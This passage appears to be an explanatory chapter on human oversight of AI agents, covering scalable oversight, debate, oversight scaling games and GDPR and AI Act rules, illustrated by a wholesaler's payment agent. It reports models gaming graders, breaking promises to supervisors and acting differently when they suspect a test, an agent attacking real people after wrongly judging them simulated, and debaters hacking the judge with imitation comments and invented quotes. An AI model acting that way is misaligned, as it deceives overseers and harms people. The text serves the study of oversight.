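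To follow this advice, a user in auto mode has to write an "ask" rule beforehand, because she won't see a prompt for an action that the classifier considers safe. Claude Code honours "ask" rules in every mode, but she has to know in advance which actions are high-stakes. The user-policy experiment suggests that "ask" is a poor choice for whole categories such as spending money. It makes more sense for a narrow class of actions where a person can find out something the software can't.

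At the wholesaler, that class is payments to new accounts, which the clerk can check by phone in the morning. An AI reviewer could handle the filing and the routine payments, and a "never" rule could protect the backups.

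## Scalable oversight: human judgment during training

The wholesaler would have less need for clerks, rules and AI reviewers if the developer had trained the agent not to pay suspicious invoices. Training works by rewarding good behaviour, so someone has to recognise good behaviour. A rater can judge a short answer to a simple question in a minute, but she might need a week to judge an audit of a year's invoices, and she could still get it wrong.

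### Work that people can't cheaply check

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, named this problem scalable oversight and illustrated it with a cleaning robot. The robot's designer may know what she wants, or be able to ask someone about a particular case, but asking often is impractical. The robot then has to extrapolate, possibly badly, from the few cases that someone checked.

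Human evaluation is expensive, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that some work is hard to evaluate however much is spent. Comparing two summaries of a novel is slow because the rater has to read the novel first, but a rater comparing two large programs may not understand either one. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues made this second difficulty part of the definition of scalable oversight, describing the systems to supervise as ones that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

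A developer could choose raters more carefully, give them better software or structure their deliberations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that such measures will fall short, because human judgment has limits that no selection process removes. Most proposals therefore use AI to help people judge AI systems.

### Where people judge in each method

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds hard judgments out of easier ones:

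1. A person splits a hard question into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the model to produce such answers directly.
5. The person takes on harder questions with the improved model as her helper, and the cycle repeats.

The person decides how to split the question and judges what the partial answers together imply. If the model learns a mistake in step 4, it may repeat that mistake when it serves as a helper in the next round.

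Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues in the same year, applies a similar idea to ratings. The developer first trains assistants for tasks that people can rate unaided, such as checking whether a quotation appears in its source. Raters then use those assistants to compare outputs on a harder task, and their comparisons train a reward model for it. An agent trained with that reward model can help people rate an even harder task. People make the comparisons at every level, but they depend more and more on the assistants' output.

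With AI feedback guided by written principles, people no longer compare individual answers. In Bai and colleagues' 2022 version, people choose and write the principles, and a model picks whichever of two answers fits them better. Its choices then train the reward model. People may also check samples of the result.

AI-written critiques point out possible flaws in a model's output before a person rates it. For example, checking a criticism that a summary omits a change of bank account is quicker than searching for omissions unaided. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2022, people who had such critiques found more flaws than people who didn't. The rater still has to decide whether each criticism is correct, and may also miss flaws that the critiques don't mention. In debate, a related method, AI systems present two opposing arguments for the rater to judge.

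In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor labels examples as well as she can without help, and the developer trains a more capable model on her labels. The developer hopes this model will learn what she intended and not copy her mistakes.

*Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. That claim is too strong if AI feedback counts as a scalable oversight protocol, because Anthropic has trained its Claude models using AI feedback guided by written principles.

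### Judging a long report in parts

Suppose the wholesaler's owners are considering buying a competitor, and an AI writes a 90-page report that recommends the purchase. No rater can judge the recommendation by skimming the report. The developer could split the job into 49 smaller judgments. A person checks each of the 40 factual claims against its source, then checks whether each of the eight sections follows from its five claims. Finally, she checks whether the recommendation follows from the sections.

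If each judgment is right with probability *q*, and errors are independent, all 49 are right with probability *q*⁴⁹.

| Each judgment is right | All 49 are right |
|---|---|
| 98% | 37% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A rater who judges each part correctly 98 per cent of the time will make at least one mistake in most 49-part reports. Many of these mistakes won't matter, since a wrong date, for example, rarely changes a recommendation. If three independent raters vote on each part, the majority is wrong only about 0.12 per cent of the time, and the chance that all 49 verdicts are right rises from 37 to 94 per cent. The gain would be smaller with AI checkers, which tend to make the same mistakes.

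Repeatedly checking the parts of a piece of work can't find a fault that lies in none of them. If a report on a competitor leaves out its pension debts, every claim in the report may still be true and every section may follow from its claims. Someone has to ask what is missing, which takes much of the expertise that splitting up the work was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Testing a method before anyone needs it

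If an AI outperforms everyone at a task, nobody can easily tell whether a method for supervising it has worked. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people use the method to try to get good answers from the model, without help from the experts. Their answers are then compared with the experts' to see how well they did. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the first sandwiching experiment as a proof of concept.

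In that experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions that were hard for them because they lacked the knowledge or had no time to read the text. The participants could chat with an unreliable AI model before answering. They did better than the model alone and than they had done unaided.

Later comparisons of people, AI and the two together have been less encouraging. For instance, the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study were no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's estimates. The people in Bowman's experiment could question the model, which may explain part of the difference. Sandwiching also needs experts who can outperform the model, so it stops working once models surpass the experts, when people would need it most.

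Burns and colleagues took a different approach in 2023. They let a small model play the part of the human supervisor and a larger model play the part of a future AI that surpasses people. They trained the large model on the small one's labels, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap between the two it recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

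The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 78, the student has recovered 60 per cent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. To reach that level, the researchers also had to train GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels. GPT-4 recovered much less of its full performance when predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to training a reward model.

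Goel and colleagues, who studied AI judges that favour models similar to themselves, also found that the gains from weak-to-strong training depended heavily on the two models knowing different things. A student model that shares its supervisor's blind spots has little basis for correcting them. A small model may therefore be a less faithful substitute for a human supervisor than it seems, since large models learn from human writing and could copy human errors especially easily.

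### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest and borrow the rating system of chess. If the overseer has a rating of *G* in a particular contest and the system it oversees has a rating of *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer an even chance, and a deficit of 400 points leaves it with 9 per cent.

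The researchers had language models play four games against each other and worked out how skill in each game rises with general ability, as measured on a public leaderboard. They then used this to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it on the leaderboard, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger system's answers about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
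|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows, with debate levelling off at about 50 per cent.

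These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, that the target is 800 points above the first overseer, and that game skill rises point for point with general ability.

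| Steps | Success at each step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but more of them are needed and each one can fail. In this example, four steps work best. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best if the game favours the system under oversight when it and its overseer are equally able.

The percentages come from simple games between models from 2025 or earlier. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and the calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent. In the code game, stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked but were no better at hiding it, so the 10 per cent partly reflects programming skill. The comparison between games is more useful than the exact percentages. In debate and wargames, greater ability helped the overseer but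 barely helped the other side, so a developer can make oversight easier by choosing the form of the contest.

### A limit that tightens after each failure

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method that works during operation and not during training. For each decision, an agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of the options is a baseline, an action assumed to be safe, such as doing nothing. Several weaker models, the overseers, also score every option. The software then picks the action with the highest value of

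usefulness − *λ* × (total difference between the overseers' scores for this action and for the baseline).

The number *λ* sets how cautious the system is. After each action, the software changes it by *η*(*ℓ* − *α*), where *ℓ* is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, *α* is the share of all actions that the user will allow to be harmful, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. If *α* is 0.05 and *η* is 0.3, a harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel one harmful action, so the long-run rate of harm can't stay above one in 20.

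Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 programming tasks. An agent wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal solution to each task. For about half the tasks, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough solution. The minimal solution served as the baseline.

| Policy | Solutions with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
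| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets mostly by falling back on the baseline, and the overseers' ability to tell good solutions from bad seems to have contributed little. Choosing the thorough solution for one task in 11 at random, and the minimal one for the rest, would also give a 5 per cent flaw rate. By the figures in the table, that would solve about 13.5 per cent of tasks, only two or three tasks fewer than the method solved.

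The method also requires knowing after each action whether it was harmful, which is often the hard part. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee weakens gradually when this information is late or noisy, and they warn that the method doesn't suit very rare catastrophes. The wholesaler might accept a 5 per cent target for misfiled invoices, but not for payments to fraudsters.

### Nothing waits for the raters

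Calibrated conservatism checks each action before it happens, though AI reviewers do the checking. The training methods, by contrast, are applied before the agent handles its first real invoice. Raters may have judged hundreds of simulated payments with the help of critiques and assistants, and their judgments shaped what the agent tends to do. But if the agent requests the €18,400 transfer at three in the morning and no gate blocks it, the payment goes through.

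Human judgment during training therefore fails the necessity test for any particular action. The raters made their judgments earlier, but about other payments. The failure is structural, since even perfect raters could not have judged an invoice that didn't exist yet. Training is also weaker than a "never" rule, because it only makes some actions less likely.

Training that makes bad actions less likely can still be worth more than a human approval gate. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 payments a year and would wrongly pay one invoice in 1,000. If better training cuts this to one in 10,000, wrong payments fall from 50 a year to five. A clerk who did as well as Anthropic's testers, who blocked fewer than one dangerous command in seven, would have stopped about seven of the 50.

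### Using the same help at a gate

These methods could also be used during operation. A critic model could check the transfer while the software holds it and alert the clerk that the account number is new and that the email address on the invoice differs by one letter from the supplier's usual one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much work on scalable oversight produces training signals, but that during operation the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

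The objection is correct. The gate makes the clerk's judgment necessary, while the critique helps her judge better, and the term "scalable oversight" tends to combine the two. There is already some evidence that this kind of help works. In the experiment on approval displays, stating the facts and the consequence more than halved the share of harmful requests that volunteers approved.

The theory behind these methods is harder to apply at a gate, where the human can be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation* points out that earlier mathematical guarantees, including those for debate, define the correct answer as whatever the human says. Its own guarantees instead depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 20 and 10 per cent, a false claim survives one check at most 30 per cent of the time. Three independent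 checks lower that limit to 2.7 per cent. Repeating a check doesn't help if it fails the same way each time, as when a clerk verifies a forged invoice by phoning the number printed on it.

Time also limits oversight. Forty-nine judgments are reasonable before a company buys a competitor, but too many before it pays for a delivery of paper. A critique is short enough for a clerk to read before approving an everyday payment, if the clerk has only a few payments to decide.

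### Models that aim at the grader

Without a gate, scalable oversight works only if the behaviour that earned high ratings in training continues in use. One reason it might not is that a model can learn to produce whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what the developer wants, so developers cannot tell the two apart by watching them in training.

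Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

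| Snapshot | Broke the promise, "grader rewards completion" | Broke the promise, "grader rewards honesty" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when the documents said the grader valued honesty. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted, rather than making it more dishonest in every case. The early figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty itself had some effect.

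The finding is limited to programming tasks and to snapshots without safety training, so it doesn't show how any released model behaves. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard training would remove the tendency. A model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets high scores, so training has no errors to correct. If raters punish a particular kind of dishonesty, the model may learn only that graders look for that kind.

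Better oversight in training helps with part of this, because a grader with good critics and assistants is harder to fool, and a model seeking its approval has to do better work. But in an office where nothing grades the agent, seeking approval no longer leads it to do what the developer intended. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor during operation as a grader, so a visible reviewer might restrain such a model as long as it expects the reviewer to catch misbehavior.

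### Models that consider whether they are being tested

Developers test a model before release to check whether training has worked. They learn less from these tests if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AISI looked for signs of this, and in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

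A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In its own audit, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to try to identify cases where awareness of a test affected a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

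In a small experiment on a closely related model, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 and 53 per cent). The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial situation, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the results hold more widely, tests that look like tests will make newer models seem better behaved than they are.

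The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, can do direct harm. During AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

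Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent that reasons this way could also conclude that an unusual invoice is part of a test and pay it overnight, when nobody is there to correct the mistake.

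## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

A rater who can't check a long piece of work may still be able to settle an argument about one line of it. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides which one won. The judge doesn't have to produce the answer or read all the work behind it, as long as the argument comes down to something she can check.

### The game and the disputed line

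Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a training game:

1. Two AI systems, which can be copies of one model, receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system told her the most true and useful things.
5. One system gains what the other loses, and training makes both better at winning.

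The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system that gives a false answer will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the error, and training will favour true answers. One proven flaw is enough to win, even against an opponent that made several good points, so each system has a reason to attack the other's weakest step. Both systems may also give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false.

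One example is a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The challenger says Lemma 23.8 contains the first mistake. The defender replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. Both accept that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. The challenger denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who understands none of these terms can still see that there must be only one, so the defender wins. The challenger can't switch to another lemma, because it has already named this one as the first mistake.

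### Why a short debate can settle a long question

The same narrowing works for sums. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reports that 1,024 invoices add up to €3.1 million, and a challenger says the total is wrong. The agent must give separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512. The judge checks that these add up to €3.1 million, and the challenger says which half contains the error. That half is split in the same way, and after ten splits only one invoice is left, which the judge reads. If she is right 99 per cent of the time at each of these 11 steps, she gets them all right about 90 per cent of the time. A million invoices would need only 20 splits.

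Irving and colleagues use a similar argument to count prime numbers, and they prove a general theorem about what a limited judge can settle. Their judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Alone, it can settle only the problems it can solve. If an adviser may show it a solution, it can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, as in a very large sudoku. With a debate of polynomial length, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly. A novice who could never examine every possible game can find the winner by watching two perfect players and counting the score.

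The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which could take more computation than any real machine has. It also assumes that the judge is always right about the small final step. It doesn't address whether training would find the optimal strategy. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit a picture showed, and the classifier saw only the six pixels they revealed. It sided with the honest program for 88.9 per cent of pictures, whereas it recognised only 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels. Neither program could fake a pixel, so lying was harder than it would be in words.

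### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often argue for a false answer in so many steps, nearly all of them true, that neither side could tell which one was wrong. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, perhaps from working it out another way, but could only say there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

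Their simplest example is a huge number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. The splitting that exposed the wrong invoice fails here because the challenger doesn't know which half to choose.

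The judge can't side with whoever claims there is a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Almost any step she checks will be right whether or not the argument has a flaw. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking ten at random finds it 1 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust only arguments small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

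The 2018 theorem still holds, since a debater with unlimited computing power would find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for that power with protocols in which an honest debater can win using a polynomial amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, they would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works.

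### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the debate short by changing what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely each combination of them is.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
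4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points if the estimator's later probabilities, or the person's judgment at the end, move in the direction the prover predicted. The estimator only has to give odds that the prover can't beat, which doesn't require finding a flaw.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In the older kind of debate, the opponent would have to choose one to attack and would miss the false one nine times in ten. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true while maintaining that one of them is false, so it gives the whole claim no credit. If the prover bets that a subclaim is more likely than that, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is

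0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can match any dishonest prover in this way, on average and with comparable computation. The estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. Three additional authors found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do is stable, because a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A long mathematical proof is usually unstable, since one false step can ruin it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. That is safer than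 accepting false ones, but the protocol may be unsuited to the thousand-page proof originally used to illustrate debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for the rest.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions, with larger AI models as the judge, but did not get truthful debates. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can find, and say that insufficient scale doesn't fully explain the failure. But their debaters were based on a model with only about a billion parameters, which may be too weak for the game.

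### Debates that people judged

Studies with human judges have given mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested debaters who could read the text and a judge who couldn't, and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than consultancy when people judged claims about COVID-19.

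Consultancy can be easy to beat because researchers often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A person who consults an AI model normally gets the answer the model favours, an arrangement called open consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested other ways of helping human judges and found no overall advantage over open consultancy. It also reports no known public test in which any scalable oversight protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern leading model.

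*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. With a single consultant, which had to argue for the false statement in half the sessions, accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent.

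People corrected some of their mistakes, but with roughly a hundred people per experiment, an accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting reached 65.3 per cent.

Carro and colleagues also used weaker AI models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 per cent before the debate to 90 per cent after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance. Someone who had just asked either model would probably have been right more often than the people who read the debates, so the study doesn't answer the objection about open consultancy.

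### Debates that weaker models judged

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compared debate with open consultancy using only AI judges. A strong model solved programming and logic problems and argued for its solutions. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic, which said whether it agreed with each solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

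| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked the work, no critic | Judge checked the work, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

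The last two columns cover only correct verdicts. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's probability of approving a wrong solution (*b*) fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its probability of approving a right one (*g*) hardly changed. Its discernment therefore rose by about as much as *b* fell.

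Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. The two conditions either both held or both failed in each of the five pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's opening statement. The critic was free to agree, so the procedure was closer to a second opinion than to the contest Irving and colleagues proposed.

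*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) used debate for its original purpose, training. The researchers wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the judge's errors. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. No humans took part in the judging, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

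Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments made to look like the judge's own, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did this almost every time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, whose reward was higher the less often the judge accepted the solution.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
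|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the correct answers, but that gap was small. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. A developer without correct answers to compare with can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop training.

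The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers penalised those that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words. It then learned to quibble over the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It invented quotations when the judge was a deliberately weakened one. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, so further rounds can help in training even though they made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

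The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. A person judging a system far more capable than herself would be in a much weaker position. In most subjects, the debaters also couldn't settle a dispute by calculation.

### When the debaters don't know the judge

The theorems above describe what the best debaters would do before a judge whose rulings they can predict. Real debaters have to learn what the judge will accept by observing her verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analyse this learning mathematically in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They ran no experiment, and the judge in their proofs is a mathematical function.

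They find that a judge's occasional errors can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes by the learner. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, if 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the learner's error rate can fall to about 1 per cent. But in some debate problems, the number of mistakes grows with the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by *d*, the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. If *d* is 10, wrong verdicts in 1 per cent of rounds could lead to mistakes in 10 per cent, up to a constant factor. The proof uses artificial problems, so it isn't clear how often real ones behave this way. But people in Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment gave the wrong verdict 42 per cent of the time, so even a mild version of the effect would matter.

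Lechner and colleagues also construct a case in which debaters who try to beat each other can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But the cooperating debaters in their model share the goal of finding the right answer, and developers can't assume that real systems do. Irving and colleagues kept the game competitive because systems that share a reward could agree on a lie.

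### Whether the payment waits for the verdict

Debate addresses discernment, one of the four tests for making judgment a precondition for action. Discernment improved in three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs. Like other training methods, debate doesn't by itself make any action wait for judgment. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, a system can answer without a debate.

The wholesaler could also run a debate at the gate. The software would hold the €18,400 payment while one system argued for it and another against it, and the clerk would read a few hundred words before deciding. As with AI-written critiques, only the gate would make the payment wait for her decision.

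A debate can also settle only what the debaters can show the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that there is no useful way to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. For the same reason, a debate could not settle whether the supplier had really changed banks, though the system arguing against the payment could point out that nobody had phoned to ask.

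## What the law requires of human oversight

Training and debate don't hold the €18,400 payment until the clerk has reviewed it. The wholesaler can choose to build a gate that does, and in some fields the law requires something similar. How much a legal rule achieves depends on whether it forbids an action until a person has judged it or only requires that a person be able to step in.

### Credit scores and Article 22

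Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest European law comes to a general requirement for human approval of automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision, but nobody has to look at the case unless the person asks.

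Baum and Laux think Article 22 is most naturally read as requiring a gate, but a person who rubber-stamps every automated decision could satisfy the wording. To prevent this, official guidance from 2018, which Chiodo and colleagues cite, requires "meaningful" oversight from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way of avoiding the rule. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, the German credit agency, supplied unfavourable information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have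 had little protection, because Article 22 wouldn't have applied to SCHUFA and the bank couldn't have explained how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

Chiodo and colleagues classify this arrangement as a weak endpoint action that the court treated as trivial monitoring. They think SCHUFA could have complied with Article 22 by using a system that involved a person throughout. But the banks control how their lending staff work, and the ruling depended on how heavily the banks relied on the score, not on how many questions anyone answered. The court didn't say how much reliance is too much, and a low override rate alone can't show whether a bank relies too heavily on the score.

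### Britain's rule of 2025

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which addresses rubber-stamping more directly than the EU's wording does. Anyone assessing whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make further regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

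The same Act made Britain's standard for human involvement more explicit but reversed the default for most decisions. A company may now put a significant decision into effect without meaningful human involvement if it informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For example, if a lender's software rejects 10,000 applicants and 2 per cent of them ask for a review, people judge only 200 of the cases. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

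### Article 14 and the power to intervene

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in such a way that the people assigned to oversee them can, as appropriate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
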